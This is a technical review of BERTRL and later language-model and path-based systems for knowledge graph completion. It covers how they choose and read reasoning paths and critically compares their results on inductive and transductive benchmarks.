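The rule treats a missing connection as stronger evidence against a fact than any path could be. This is a bold assumption in an incomplete graph, where the connection may be missing for the same reason as the fact. *Soft Reasoning Paths for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 82% of test triples in the full WN18RR dataset, and 27% in the full FB15k-237, have no path of two or three links. These figures don't show how often the rule hurt BERTRL in its own tests, which use smaller subsets of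 the datasets and also allow one-link paths. But they suggest the rule would be a poor choice for the full WN18RR.

A true answer without a path can still rank reasonably well if most other candidates also lack one. For example, if 31 of 51 candidates lack a path, including the true answer, the 20 with paths rank above them. The true answer then ranks between 21st and 51st, depending on how the evaluation breaks ties.

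BERTRL's search also can't find some kinds of evidence. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anchoring Path for Inductive Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, give the example of Morgan Freeman, who performs in *The Shawshank Redemption*, which is a drama. This makes it likely that his profession is actor, but the chain never reaches the entity "actor". Their system, APST, therefore also uses paths that contain only one of the candidate triple's two entities.

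The minimum score saves computing time and is often right. A wrong candidate chosen at random from a distant part of the graph may well have no path to the head, so BERTRL can reject it immediately. The correct ranking then comes from the graph search and is no evidence that BERT understood a path.

### Training on one path at a time

BERTRL uses the same cross-entropy loss as KG-BERT, except that each example τ is now a triple with one of its paths:

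L = −Σ over τ of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a true triple and 0 for a negative triple, and p is the probability BERT assigns to the triple being true.

Zha and colleagues make ten negative triples for each true one by replacing its head or tail. KG-BERT takes replacements from the whole graph, but BERTRL takes them from entities within a few links of both the original head and tail. In the Roosevelt triple, Chicago can replace Washington because it is two links from both Roosevelt and Washington, in each case through the USA.

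Nearby replacements make harder negatives, because BERT can't reject Chicago by its type alone. They are also more likely to be usable for training, because an entity close to Roosevelt usually has a path to him, and BERTRL can't train on a triple without a path. The test is easier in this respect, because its wrong candidates are random entities.

The labels are a bigger problem, because the graph shows that a triple is true but not which path supports it. BERTRL therefore labels every sampled path of a true triple as positive. In the Roosevelt example, all three Washington paths get y = 1, including the one that relies on a cousin's workplace. Machine-learning researchers call this a multi-instance problem, in which a label applies to a group of examples but perhaps only one of them justifies it.

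Zha and colleagues expected these false associations to do damage and were surprised that BERT coped. The negative triples suggest a reason. Suppose BERT sees a certain kind of path n₊ times with true triples and n₋ times with negative ones, and nothing else distinguishes the cases. The loss is then lowest when BERT gives that kind of path the score

p = n₊ / (n₊ + n₋)

An irrelevant path with a positive label does little harm if similar paths also appear with negative labels. With ten negatives per true triple, a path that is irrelevant to the fact and equally common for true and negative triples has a best score of 1/11, or 0.09. A useful path that occurs with 80% of the true triples and 2% of the negative ones has a best score of 0.8 / (0.8 + 10 × 0.02) = 0.80.

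This argument assumes that BERT starts without a preference among paths, but Su and colleagues argue in their paper on sentence transformers that pre-trained models have one. They consider the true triple (Sarah Michelle Gellar, profession, actor). One path goes from Gellar to her gender, then to another woman, then to that woman's profession, which is also actor. The same chain of relations could lead to a director. But because the path is short and repeats the word "profession", a language model tends to rate it as similar to the triple from the start, and training on the positive label then reinforces this mistake. For this reason, their system, KRST, filters out unreliable paths before training. KRST scores a path by how similar its text is to the triple, so it may be more vulnerable to shared words than BERTRL.

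APST avoids giving every path its triple's label by taking the maximum path score during training as well as testing. For a true triple, the loss depends only on the highest-scoring path, so training doesn't push up the scores of the others. But if an irrelevant path scores highest early on, training pushes up that path's score instead.

### One path, all paths or a list of links

Scoring one path at a time loses information, so Zha and colleagues compared it with two formats that keep more. One puts all the paths between the head and tail entities into a single input. The other, the edge list, writes out the links in the part of the graph around the two entities, one after another. The table shows Hits@1 in the inductive setting on a subset of FB15k-237, for three sizes of training graph.

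| Input | 1,000 triples | 2,000 triples | 5,223 triples (full) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge list | 0.361 | 0.398 | 0.463 |
| All paths together | 0.351 | 0.461 | 0.505 |
| Single paths, 5 chosen at random | 0.466 | 0.490 | 0.532 |
| Single paths, 10 chosen at random | 0.449 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Single paths, standard BERTRL | 0.441 | 0.493 | 0.541 |

Zha and colleagues attribute the edge list's poor result to its lack of order. BERT has to recognize which links share an entity before it can look for a pattern, whereas a path already presents the links in sequence. For combined paths, they think BERT struggles to learn from complex inputs when it has little training data. They also suspect that one path is usually enough to predict a fact in these datasets, so the extra information would be of little use.

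The results fit the explanation about training data fairly well. Standard BERTRL beats the combined format by 9.0 points with 1,000 training triples, but by only 3.2 points with 2,000 and 3.6 with the full set. Single paths also give BERT more examples to learn from. With ten negatives for each of the 5,223 triples and up to three paths per triple, one pass through the data can contain about 172,000 inputs, compared with at most about 57,000 when the paths are combined.

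The lead on the full training set is not very reliable, though. The version with ten random paths did slightly worse on 5,223 triples than on 2,000, which suggests that differences of a few points may be noise. On the full set, the three single-path versions range from 0.500 to 0.541, which includes the combined format's 0.505. The edge list trails more clearly there.

The graph is also unusually sparse. *PEARL* (Yang, Li and Qu, 2026) counted paths in the four inductive subsets of FB15k-237. In v1, the subset Zha and colleagues used, there are 2.7 paths on average, and only 16% of cases have more than three. In v4 the average is 15.1, and 48% have more than three. This may explain why sampling more than three paths didn't help BERTRL. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about denser graphs, where a combined input would be much longer and a sample of three would miss more.

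Larger language models do better with edge lists. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions about pieces of a graph, each with 200 links and written in five text formats. JSON, a structured format, had the highest average accuracy at 0.42, but the edge list was close behind and was the best format for three of the seven models. The two worst formats averaged 0.35 and 0.34. These models answered questions about links in the prompt, whereas BERTRL predicts missing links, so the results aren't directly comparable. They do show that the edge list's last place with BERT, fine-tuned on a few thousand triples, doesn't hold for language models in general.

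One of the five tasks that Markowitz and colleagues tested supports Zha and colleagues' explanation. When asked for the shortest path between two entities among 200 links, Amazon's Nova Pro reached 47% in its best format, and no other model exceeded 17%. This was the hardest task for these 2024 models, though newer ones may well do better. BERTRL leaves this step to a search algorithm.

Putting several paths in one input has since become practical. *PathMind* (2025) fine-tunes a large language model on prompts that contain a query and several selected paths, so the model can compare the paths before it answers.

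### Input length and running time

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, which is another reason to use single paths. The edge lists in *KG-LLM-Bench* averaged 2,645 tokens for 200 links, or about 13 per link. At that rate, a path of three links takes about 40 tokens, and 512 tokens hold fewer than 40 links, even without the question. The part of the graph around two entities can easily exceed that limit, since its size grows exponentially with the search distance.

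Su and colleagues found that in KRST, entity descriptions of more than 20 words usually made the text too long for the model, so the end had to be cut off. They used short descriptions in KRST, and in APST they gave detailed descriptions only to the entities at the two ends of a path.

Scoring one path at a time keeps each input short but increases the number of inputs. KG-BERT runs once per candidate, while BERTRL runs once per path, so a query with 51 candidates and an average of 2.7 paths each takes about 138 runs. That is manageable, and Zha and colleagues ran their experiments on a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. Ranking every entity in a large graph takes far more runs. KG-BERT needed about 595 million for the full FB15k-237 test, and BERTRL would need more if candidates had more than one path on average, even though it skips those with none. BERTRL would also have to search for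 the paths. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that it is much slower than RuleN at test time.

One proposal is to replace BERT with a generative model such as T5, which would receive the head and relation and write out the tail. A list of permitted names, arranged as a tree, would stop it from producing anything that isn't an entity in the graph. The model would no longer have to score every candidate, but it would lose BERTRL's reasoning path, because BERTRL needs a tail before it can search for a path from the head.

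A faster method could also shortlist the candidates before the path search. Zha and colleagues warned that such a filter might become the performance bottleneck, but Hou and colleagues later built a system that uses one. It encodes the query and the candidates separately, so it can compute the candidates' vectors in advance and quickly compare them with the query's. Only the highest-scoring candidates go on to the path search, which matters for a graph like Wikidata5M, where each query has about 4.6 million possible answers. However, the system will miss a correct answer that isn't shortlisted, even if a good path supports it.

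## Does reading paths help with entities the model has never seen?

BERTRL does much better than KG-BERT on facts about entities that were absent from training. The main difference between the two systems is that BERTRL gives BERT a reasoning path to read. But reading the path doesn't explain the whole gap, because BERTRL's path search also filters out some candidates before BERT scores any.

### What separate entities rule out

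Teru and colleagues made each inductive dataset from two pieces of an existing knowledge graph. They removed the first piece, made up of randomly chosen entities and the entities around them, then sampled the second from what was left. A model trains on the first piece, then receives most of the second piece's links and has to predict the rest.

No test fact mentions an entity from the training graph, so even a model that memorized that graph would have neither the answer to a test query nor any of the facts needed to infer it. Only general patterns carry over, such as a rule or the kind of entity that usually goes with a relation.

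BERT may still have learned about some of the entities in the second piece during pre-training. Comparing BERTRL with KG-BERT partly controls for this. In the experiments by Zha and colleagues, both systems use BERT-base and the same names, without descriptions, so both have access to whatever BERT learned about an entity.

### Results on unseen entities

Zha and colleagues tested one inductive subset each of WN18RR, FB15k-237 and NELL-995. NELL-995 comes from NELL, a program that continually extracts facts from the web. They allowed paths of up to three links and ranked each test fact against 50 random negatives. The test sets are small, with 188, 205 and 476 facts respectively, according to *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (Ott, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2024).

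| System | WN18RR, Hits@1 | FB15k-237, Hits@1 | NELL-995, Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleN | 0.745 | 0.415 | 0.638 |
| GraIL | 0.769 | 0.390 | 0.554 |
| KG-BERT | 0.436 | 0.341 | 0.244 |
| BERTRL | 0.755 | 0.541 | 0.715 |

BERTRL beats KG-BERT by 32 points on WordNet, 20 on Freebase and 47 on NELL. Of the two systems that don't use language, RuleN does better on Freebase and NELL, and BERTRL beats it by 13 points on Freebase (about 26 test facts) and 8 on NELL (about 37). The other, GraIL, beats BERTRL on WordNet, but only by about three facts out of 188.

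KG-BERT looks better on MRR. On Freebase its MRR is 0.500, ahead of RuleN's 0.462 and GraIL's 0.469, even though it has the lowest Hits@1 of the four. The two measures together show how badly a system misses when it misses:

average reciprocal rank of the misses = (MRR − Hits@1) / (1 − Hits@1)

This gives 0.24 for KG-BERT, roughly what it would score if it ranked the right answer fourth in every miss, and 0.08 for RuleN, which corresponds to about twelfth place. KG-BERT often ranks the right answer near the top using names alone, whereas RuleN has little basis for ranking answers when none of its rules apply.

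BERTRL gives candidates without a path the minimum score, which probably explains some of its lead over KG-BERT. If KG-BERT ranks the true answer third, behind two such candidates, BERTRL can rank it first even if BERT learns nothing from its path. Random negatives make this more likely. Ott and colleagues argue that most of them have an obviously wrong type, and *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) found that closeness in the graph is often enough to score well. A better control would have let KG-BERT rank only the candidates that have a path, but Zha and colleagues report no such test.

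### Paths without names

Li, Wang and Mao (2023), in *Inductive Relation Prediction from Relational Paths and Context with Hierarchical Transformers*, tested how well paths work without language. They trained a small transformer, REPORT, from scratch on sequences of relations. It treats each relation as an arbitrary symbol and receives no entity names, so it can't recall anything about the entities. Its input also includes the relations attached to the head and tail entities, which roughly indicate each entity's type.

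On the WordNet subset that Zha and colleagues used, REPORT has an MRR of 0.810, against BERTRL's 0.792. On the Freebase subset, REPORT has 0.532, against BERTRL's 0.605. The comparison isn't exact, because REPORT follows paths of up to four links. But both papers rank against 50 random negatives, and their figures for RuleN and GraIL agree to within two points.

Most of REPORT's performance came from the paths. Removing them cut its Hits@10 from 88.0% to 27.7% on WordNet and from 71.7% to 38.5% on Freebase. Guessing would give about 20%. So sequences of relations help with unseen entities, and a model can learn to use them without recognizing any names, though some of that help could come from the mere existence of a path. Names and pre-training seem to add around seven points of MRR on Freebase and nothing on WordNet.

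### Why word senses gain least

Zha and colleagues point out that the Freebase and NELL datasets have more relations than WordNet and cover the kind of general knowledge that BERT picks up in pre-training. The number of relations affects how many training examples there are of each. The WordNet subset has 9 relations and 6,670 training links, or about 741 links per relation, compared with about 29 for Freebase and 114 for NELL. With hundreds of examples, RuleN and GraIL can learn what a relation implies without knowing what its name means. GraIL's Hits@1 on WordNet is the same with 2,000 training links as with all 6,670, which suggests it had little left to learn from that dataset.

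Many WordNet facts may also need only a simple rule. *Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Relational Digraph* (2021) groups the test facts of the full WN18RR by the distance between their two entities. In 34.9% of them, another link connects the two directly. The three graph-based systems compared had MRRs between 0.98 and 0.99 on these facts, but the best MRR at a distance of two links was 0.56. Where a one-link rule such as "if x is related in form to y, then y is related in form to x" is enough, language can add almost nothing.

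Names are also less informative in WordNet. A person's name suggests a person, but "note" could be a banknote or a musical note, and BERTRL doesn't receive the definitions that would show which one is meant. Ott and colleagues add that WordNet's entities have no strong types, so a system gains less from knowing what type of entity is missing.

The same pattern appears in later systems. *MKGL* (2024) reports results on the same two subsets for a system built on a large language model, with all entities as candidates. The system's Hits@1 is 0.700 on WordNet and 0.400 on Freebase, compared with 0.653 and 0.309 for the best system without language on each. GraIL no longer beats RuleN on WordNet under this harder test, scoring 0.554 against 0.635. PEARL (Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to select paths but not to compute the final score. Its MRR is 0.804 on the WordNet subset,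 slightly above BERTRL's, and 0.506 on the Freebase subset, ten points below BERTRL's.

Graph models pre-trained on other knowledge graphs have since caught up on Freebase. *Knowledge Reasoning Language Model* (2025) combines a language model with a graph model and has an MRR of 0.541 on the Freebase subset, compared with 0.530 for MOTIF, a pre-trained model that uses only the graph. By contrast, *MKGL* led the best graph-only system in its own comparison by about eleven points.

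### Learning from a thousand links

Zha and colleagues also cut each training graph to about 1,000 links, keeping the relations in the same proportions. They left the test graph whole, so the systems had as many paths to use as before but fewer examples from which to learn what the paths mean.

| System | WN18RR, Hits@1 | FB15k-237, Hits@1 | NELL-995, Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleN | 0.649 | 0.207 | 0.282 |
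| GraIL | 0.516 | 0.273 | 0.295 |
| KG-BERT | 0.364 | 0.288 | 0.236 |
| BERTRL | 0.713 | 0.441 | 0.622 |

With fewer links, RuleN loses half its score on Freebase and more than half on NELL. A thousand links spread over 180 relations leave about six examples of each, too few to estimate how reliable a rule is. BERTRL's score drops much less. It scores 0.441 with a fifth of the Freebase links, compared with 0.415 for RuleN with all of them, and 0.622 with a tenth of the NELL links, compared with 0.554 for GraIL with all of them.

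This is the best evidence in the study that pre-training helps BERT use paths. KG-BERT's score on NELL is almost the same with 1,000 links as with 10,063, so BERTRL's large lead there doesn't come from recognizing the head and tail by name. BERT presumably starts with some idea of what "president of" and "capital of" mean and needs only a few examples to connect them with "work at".

The result could also come from associations BERT learned from Wikipedia. A path also names the entities in the middle, and BERT may already associate those names with the ones at the ends. The path could then help BERT recall these associations without applying a rule. The renaming tests by Sakai and colleagues would help to separate these explanations, but their study covers four other systems. Fine-tuning BERTRL from random weights would show how much pre-training contributes overall.

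### When the entities are familiar

BERTRL's advantage shrinks in the transductive setting, where an embedding method can use what it has learned about each entity. Zha and colleagues trained on the same graphs and tested on other facts about the same entities. They added two methods to the comparison: TuckER, an embedding method, and MINERVA, which learns to walk through the graph from the head entity to an answer.

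| System | WN18RR, Hits@1 | FB15k-237, Hits@1 | NELL-995, Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleN | 0.646 | 0.603 | 0.636 |
| GraIL | 0.644 | 0.494 | 0.615 |
| MINERVA | 0.632 | 0.534 | 0.553 |
| TuckER | 0.600 | 0.615 | 0.729 |
| BERTRL | 0.655 | 0.620 | 0.686 |

When the test entities also appear in training, BERTRL is only half a point ahead of TuckER on Freebase and scores below it on NELL. RuleN comes within two points of BERTRL on Freebase, after trailing by 13 in the inductive test. One likely reason is that a rule system can now use rules about particular entities. Ott and colleagues give the example that a person born in Amsterdam is probably Dutch, a rule that doesn't help in a graph without Amsterdam. The test facts differ between the two settings, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

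With 1,000 training links, BERTRL leads again, scoring 0.517 on Freebase against 0.407 for TuckER and 0.374 for RuleN. Part of its lead over TuckER arises because some test entities are missing from the smaller training graph, and Zha and colleagues give TuckER the minimum score for any triple that contains one.

### Relations absent from training

A rule system can't predict a relation it has never encountered, because it treats each relation as a label and ignores what the words in it mean. BERT at least has the words in the relation's name to work with. Zha and colleagues trained on only 50 or 100 of the 180 relations in the Freebase subset, then tested on relations missing from training.

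| System | 50 training relations, Hits@1 | 100 training relations, Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|
| KG-BERT | 0.266 | 0.450 |
| BERTRL | 0.485 | 0.500 |

With 50 relations in training, paths give BERTRL a 22-point lead, even though the paths can also contain unfamiliar relations. With 100, the lead is only 5 points, which may be just two or three facts. Those 100 relations account for 75% of the original training links, so if the 205 test facts divide the same way, only about 52 have an unseen relation.

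Success seems to depend on whether training included a relation with similar wording. Freebase names its relations in levels, like folders on a computer, so related ones often share words. Zha and colleagues list the best and worst cases with 50 training relations, along with similar relations that they picked out by hand:

| Unseen relation | Hits@1 | Similar relations in training |
|---|---|---|
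| Format of a film | 1.000 | Genre of a film, language of a film |
| Spouse in a marriage | 1.000 | Type of union in a marriage |
| Team of a professional athlete | 1.000 | Current team of a football player |
| Languages spoken by an ethnic group | 0.250 | Languages of a person |
| Artist on a record label | 0.100 | None |
| Place of origin of an artist | 0.000 | None |

The athlete example is encouraging, because a model that has learned which paths support a footballer's current team can reasonably use them for other athletes. The film example is less impressive, since a film's genre is weak evidence of its format. BERT may have learned only that the answer should be a property of films, which would eliminate most of 50 random candidates. The ethnic-group relation scores only 0.250 despite a close match in training.

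Six examples from the two ends of the range can't establish how strong the pattern is. A proper test would measure the similarity in wording for every unseen relation, without looking at the scores first. The experiment shows that BERT can transfer something between similarly worded relations, which could be a rule or just the expected type of answer.

### Longer paths

If BERTRL combines facts, it should do better when it can use longer paths. In *Predicting from a Different Perspective in Re-ranking Model*, Iwamoto and Kaneiwa (2024) trained separate versions of BERTRL with paths of at most one, two and three links. They used the same three inductive datasets and tested how high each version ranked the true answer among 50 candidates.

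| Longest path | WN18RR, Hits@1 | FB15k-237, Hits@1 | NELL-995, Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 0.630 | 0.329 | 0.466 |
| Two links | 0.729 | 0.410 | 0.639 |
| Three links | 0.793 | 0.578 | 0.731 |

Each extra link improves the score on every dataset. On Freebase, the one-link version is no better than KG-BERT, which scores 0.341 without reading any path. Most of the gain there comes with the third link. On WordNet, the three-link version scores 0.793, above GraIL's 0.769, although Zha and colleagues measured only 0.755 for BERTRL with the same limit. GraIL's narrow win on WordNet is evidently not robust.

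Allowing longer paths may help BERT because two or three links can support inferences that a single link can't. It may also help by connecting more candidates to the head. If a true answer is three links away, a limit of two leaves BERT with no path to read for it. Raising the limit to three provides one, and the answer might then rank first just because few of the random wrong candidates have a path.

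The distances in the full WN18RR show how large this effect could be. The two entities are one link apart in 34.9% of test facts, two apart in 9.3% and three apart in 21.5%. Raising the limit from one link to two and then three therefore raises the share of true answers with any path from 35% to 44% to 66%. (Hou and colleagues counted fewer two- and three-link paths in this dataset, perhaps because they treated the direction of links differently.) The shares will be different in the smaller inductive subset, but they can't fall as the limit rises. Standard BERTRL leaves out triples without a path, so a higher limit also gives it more training examples.

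Iwamoto and Kaneiwa also found that the versions give different answers. On Freebase, the top 100 candidates of the one-link and three-link versions overlap by only 28%. The three-link version's candidates lie closer together in the graph. Among its top ten, 64% of pairs are within two links of each other, compared with 28% for the one-link version. On WordNet, the figures are 34% and 6%.

They attribute this to the rules each version learns, but the number of connected candidates could also explain it. Few entities are one link from the head, so the one-link version has to fill much of its top ten with unconnected entities from all over the graph. The three-link version has many more connected candidates, all in the same neighbourhood.

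### Combining two path lengths

Iwamoto and Kaneiwa used the disagreement between versions to build a better system, ReDistLP. The two-link version ranks the candidates, and the three-link version then re-ranks them. To see why disagreement helps, suppose the two-link version places A and B above the true answer, and the three-link version places B and C above it. If only the top three candidates from the first ranking are re-ranked, C is dropped. The three-link version then places only B above the true answer, which moves up from third place to second.

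This requires knowing where the true answer is, so it only works as an ideal case. With that knowledge, Hits@1 on Freebase would be 0.705. The practical version that worked best simply averages the two scores for each candidate:

| System | WN18RR, Hits@1 | FB15k-237, Hits@1 | NELL-995, Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-link version alone | 0.793 | 0.578 | 0.731 |
| ReDistLP, average of both | 0.796 | 0.634 | 0.748 |

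The gain is substantial only on Freebase, and it may have little to do with path length. Averaging two separately trained models often improves accuracy, and Iwamoto and Kaneiwa don't compare ReDistLP with an average of two three-link versions. They also trained the two-link version in ReDistLP on pairs with no path, with "None" as the context, so it can score unconnected candidates by their names, as KG-BERT does. This would help whenever the true answer has no path.

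To isolate the benefit of longer paths, a test would have to keep the same candidates connected and change only what BERT reads. For example, researchers could fine-tune and test one version on complete three-link paths and another on the same paths with the middle triple removed. Since both versions would have paths for the same candidates, any difference in Hits@1 would have to come from the missing triple.

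## How have later systems chosen and read paths?

BERTRL keeps up to three paths between two entities, taking shorter ones first, and relies on BERT to separate the useful ones from the rest. Later systems filter the paths beforehand, combine evidence from many of them, or learn a substitute when no path connects the two entities. Some score higher than BERTRL, but better path selection accounts for only part of the gain. Recent graph models that use no text perform almost as well as a language-based system on unseen entities.

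### A useless path that looks relevant

KRST (Su et al., 2023) is designed to remove paths that a language model would score too highly. One such path links Sarah Michelle Gellar, through her gender, to another woman who is an actor. A longer path is better evidence of Gellar's profession because it leads to other film performers. It runs from Gellar to *Small Soldiers*, in which she performed, then to DreamWorks, which made both that film and *The Island*, and then to Sean, who performed in *The Island* and whose profession is actor.

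Su and colleagues therefore judge reliability from the graph instead of the text. They count the paths between the head and tail that follow a given sequence of relations, and call this number the support. Two ratios build on it:

confidence = support / (paths from the head with the same relations, wherever they end)

coverage = support / (paths from the head with the same number of links, whatever their relations)

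Suppose, using invented counts, that the graph contains 1,000 other women, each with one listed profession, and 300 of them are actors. Suppose also that the route through DreamWorks leads to 50 listed professions, 40 of which are "actor".

| Path | Paths ending at "actor" | Same relations, any end | Same length, any relations | Confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through gender | 300 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
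| Through DreamWorks | 40 | 50 | 2,000,000 | 0.80 | 0.00002 |

The DreamWorks path scores higher on confidence, while the gender path scores higher on coverage. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with length, so long paths score lower on coverage even when they are good evidence.

KRST drops paths with a confidence below 0.005 or, in another version, a coverage below 0.00001. Both paths in the table would pass either filter. The gender path leads to many women, but many of those women are actors, so its confidence stays high.

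The result changes if confidence is calculated from the tail, by dividing the support by the number of paths from any head that follow the same relations to "actor". Every woman in the example has about 300 such paths, so Gellar's share is about 0.001, and the filter drops the path.

Neither ratio depends on the relation being predicted. For example, the path from Franklin Roosevelt through the USA to its capital leads only to Washington D.C., so its confidence is 1 both for the candidate (Franklin Roosevelt, work at, Washington D.C.) and for the false candidate (Franklin Roosevelt, born in, Washington D.C.). RuleN's confidence measures how often a rule's conclusion is true, but KRST's measures only how narrowly a path points to one entity, so the language model still has to determine which relation the path supports.

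### Comparing two vectors

BERTRL gives BERT the candidate triple and a path in one input, so every layer can compare their words. KRST encodes the two texts separately, using a sentence transformer, which is a model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The score is the highest cosine similarity between the triple's vector and the vector of any of its paths:

score(h, r, t) = max over ρ of cos(s(h, r, t), s(ρ))

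Here s turns a text into a vector and ρ is a path. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. Training reduces this loss:

loss = 1 − cos, for a true triple and one of its paths

loss = max(0, cos − m), for a negative triple and one of its paths

With a margin m of 0.2, for example, a negative pair adds 0.3 to the loss at a cosine of 0.5 and nothing at a cosine of 0.1. Cross-entropy would keep pushing the second pair apart. Su and colleagues avoid this because a path can fail to support a triple without being its opposite in meaning. The two texts share at least the names of the head and tail.

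BERTRL writes each triple in its stored direction, but KRST always writes the path from head to tail and reverses the words of a relation when it follows a link backwards. For example, "person gender" becomes "gender person", which is clumsy English but keeps the path in order.

### Did the filter help?

Su and colleagues used the same inductive datasets and the same negative test triples as Zha and colleagues.

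| System | WN18RR, Hits@1 | FB15k-237, Hits@1 | NELL-995, Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTRL | 0.755 | 0.541 | 0.715 |
| KRST, no filter | 0.803 | 0.602 | 0.633 |
| KRST, coverage filter | 0.835 | 0.573 | 0.554 |
| KRST, confidence filter | 0.809 | 0.600 | 0.649 |

KRST beats BERTRL on WordNet and Freebase but loses on NELL. The filter can't be the main reason for the wins, because KRST is five or six points ahead without it. On Freebase, the unfiltered version has the best Hits@1, though its lead over the confidence version is less than one test fact.

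KRST differs from BERTRL in other ways that could explain the gains. It uses a newer pre-trained model, all-mpnet-base-v2, instead of BERT-base. It also searches for paths of up to five links instead of three, which connects more true answers to the head. BERTRL's results are also uncertain by a few points. Using the higher BERTRL scores that Iwamoto and Kaneiwa measured would reduce the confidence version's lead to about two points on both WordNet and Freebase.

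The confidence filter helps more clearly in the transductive setting, where it raises Hits@1 from 0.576 to 0.639 on Freebase and from 0.618 to 0.694 on NELL.

Whether KRST trails BERTRL on NELL seems to depend on the amount of training data. With about 1,000 training links, KRST scores 0.637 and BERTRL 0.622. With ten times as many, KRST improves only to 0.649, while BERTRL reaches 0.715. KRST also gains nothing from extra data on WordNet. It may rely mostly on what its encoder learned about similarity before fine-tuning. BERTRL can compare individual words of the triple and the path, which may let it learn more from additional examples.

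### Rare paths in a medical graph

Turning paths into text can also help with rare paths. *Path-based knowledge reasoning with textual semantic information for medical knowledge graph completion* (Lan, He and colleagues, 2021) uses a Chinese graph of diseases, symptoms, examinations and drugs, in which about 42% of paths and 36% of entities occur only once. A method that treats every path as a separate feature can learn almost nothing from a single occurrence, but BERT can give a rare path a vector close to those of similar, more common paths.

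In one example, the graph links a congenital defect of the lung veins to respiratory distress, and respiratory distress to the department of respiratory medicine. The system should infer that this department also handles the defect. It writes each path as ordinary sentences, and BERT turns them into a vector πᵢ. The system then weighs all the paths between the two entities:

aᵢ = softmaxᵢ(tanh(πᵢT) · δ)

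p = sigmoid(tanh(Σᵢ aᵢπᵢ) · δ)

The vector δ represents the relation to be predicted, T is a learned matrix, and p is the probability that the fact is true. Unlike BERTRL, which uses only the highest-scoring path, this method lets several paths contribute to one prediction, with weights that depend on the relation. This matters in a graph where as many as 622 paths can connect two entities.

Lan and colleagues measured mean average precision, which is high when true facts rank above false ones.

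| System | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| PRA, with each path as a separate feature | 43.8 |
| Best earlier path model, with entity types | 48.9 |
| BERT for descriptions of entity types | 51.9 |
| BERT for whole paths | 54.5 |

The gain over the earlier model averages 5.7 points but varies widely between relations. The whole-path version does better than both of the two strongest earlier models on 12 of the 17 relations and worse than at least one of them on the other five. It gains 22 points on body parts related to a disease and loses 23 on symptoms related to another symptom.

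The five relations that get worse all have a disease or symptom as the answer, while every relation whose answer is a body part, department, drug or examination improves, possibly because disease names often mention the affected organ, so BERT could guess the body part without using the path. Lan and colleagues didn't test a model such as KG-BERT, which receives the names without a path, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the names and how much from the paths.

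### A substitute for missing paths

Better path selection doesn't help when no path connects the two entities, so Su and colleagues' next system, APST, also uses paths that contain only one of them. They report that it had the best result in 30 of 36 tests. Hou and colleagues' 2025 system, SRP-KGC, instead learns a "soft path" for each relation, made of eight or ten trainable vectors that follow the relation's name in BERT's input. These vectors go where word vectors normally would, but they don't correspond to any words.

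Training brings the soft path for a relation close to the real paths that connect its true triples. For "work at", these might include the path from a president to a country and on to its capital. The system also trains every query to match its correct answer:

loss = −log [exp(cos(q, t)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(q, tᵢ)/τ)]

Here q is the vector for the query, t is the correct answer, and the sum covers t and the answers to other queries in the same training batch. The temperature τ starts at 0.05, a low value that magnifies small differences in cosine. If the correct answer has a cosine of 0.6 and the only alternative has 0.5, the correct answer gets a probability of 0.88.

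To answer a query, SRP-KGC works through three steps:

1. Compare every candidate with the head and relation, then with the head and soft path, and add the two cosines.
2. Search for paths of two or three links from the head to the highest-scoring candidates.
3. Compare each path with the soft path and add the best cosine to the candidate's score.

Hou and colleagues illustrate this with the task of predicting the language of the film *Contact*. When the model uses only the relation's name, it ranks English seventh, behind Greek and Japanese. Adding the soft path moves English to second, with a score of 1.025 against 1.034 for Japanese. Adding the real paths raises English to 1.458 and Japanese to only 1.262, which puts English first.

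On the full FB15k-237 dataset, SRP-KGC has a Hits@1 of 0.353, compared with 0.246 for SimKGC, the BERT system it builds on. On WN18RR, the scores are 0.636 and 0.587.

In a separate test on the 5,560 Freebase facts that have no path of two or three links, using the soft path instead of the relation's name raises Hits@1 from 0.180 to 0.244. The soft path probably helps by giving a richer description of the relation and the kind of answer it takes. The gain doesn't come from multi-hop inference, because every pair of entities with the same relation shares the same soft path, which therefore contains no evidence about a particular pair.

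The evidence for path reading is stronger where real paths exist. Hou and colleagues tested a version that changed only the last step, comparing each path with the plain relation instead of the soft path. MRR on Freebase fell from 0.417 to 0.338. Both versions can use the same paths, so the existence of a path can't easily explain the difference. SRP-KGC also leaves out the names of entities in the middle of a path. It therefore seems to have learned which sequences of relations support a given relation, which is close to learning a rule.

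SRP-KGC is also faster than BERTRL. It ranks answers for a batch of 512 in 15 seconds, while BERTRL takes 60 seconds with the same kind of shortlist and about 36 minutes without one.

SRP-KGC's inductive results are less informative. With 50 candidates, it has a Hits@10 of 97.8% on the first WordNet subset, but SimKGC reaches 95.8% without using any paths, which leaves almost no room for paths to help. SRP-KGC also isn't best on every subset. SimKGC beats it by 0.1 points on the third WordNet subset, and GLAR, which works on pieces of the graph, beats it by 1.1 points on the fourth Freebase subset.

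### A transformer trained without text

A transformer can also learn from paths without any language pre-training. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) trained one, *CoKE*, from scratch on sequences of entities and relations, using a learned vector in place of each name. CoKE has 12 layers, like BERT-base, but about 10 million parameters for FB15k-237, compared with BERT-base's 110 million.

CoKE uses BERT's fill-in-the-blank training. A typical training sequence starts with Barack Obama, followed by the relations "has child", "lives in" and "official language", and ends with English. CoKE hides the first or last entity and learns to restore it. The sequence leaves out Obama's daughter and the country where she lives, so the model has to connect Obama to English using the relations and what it has stored in its weights.

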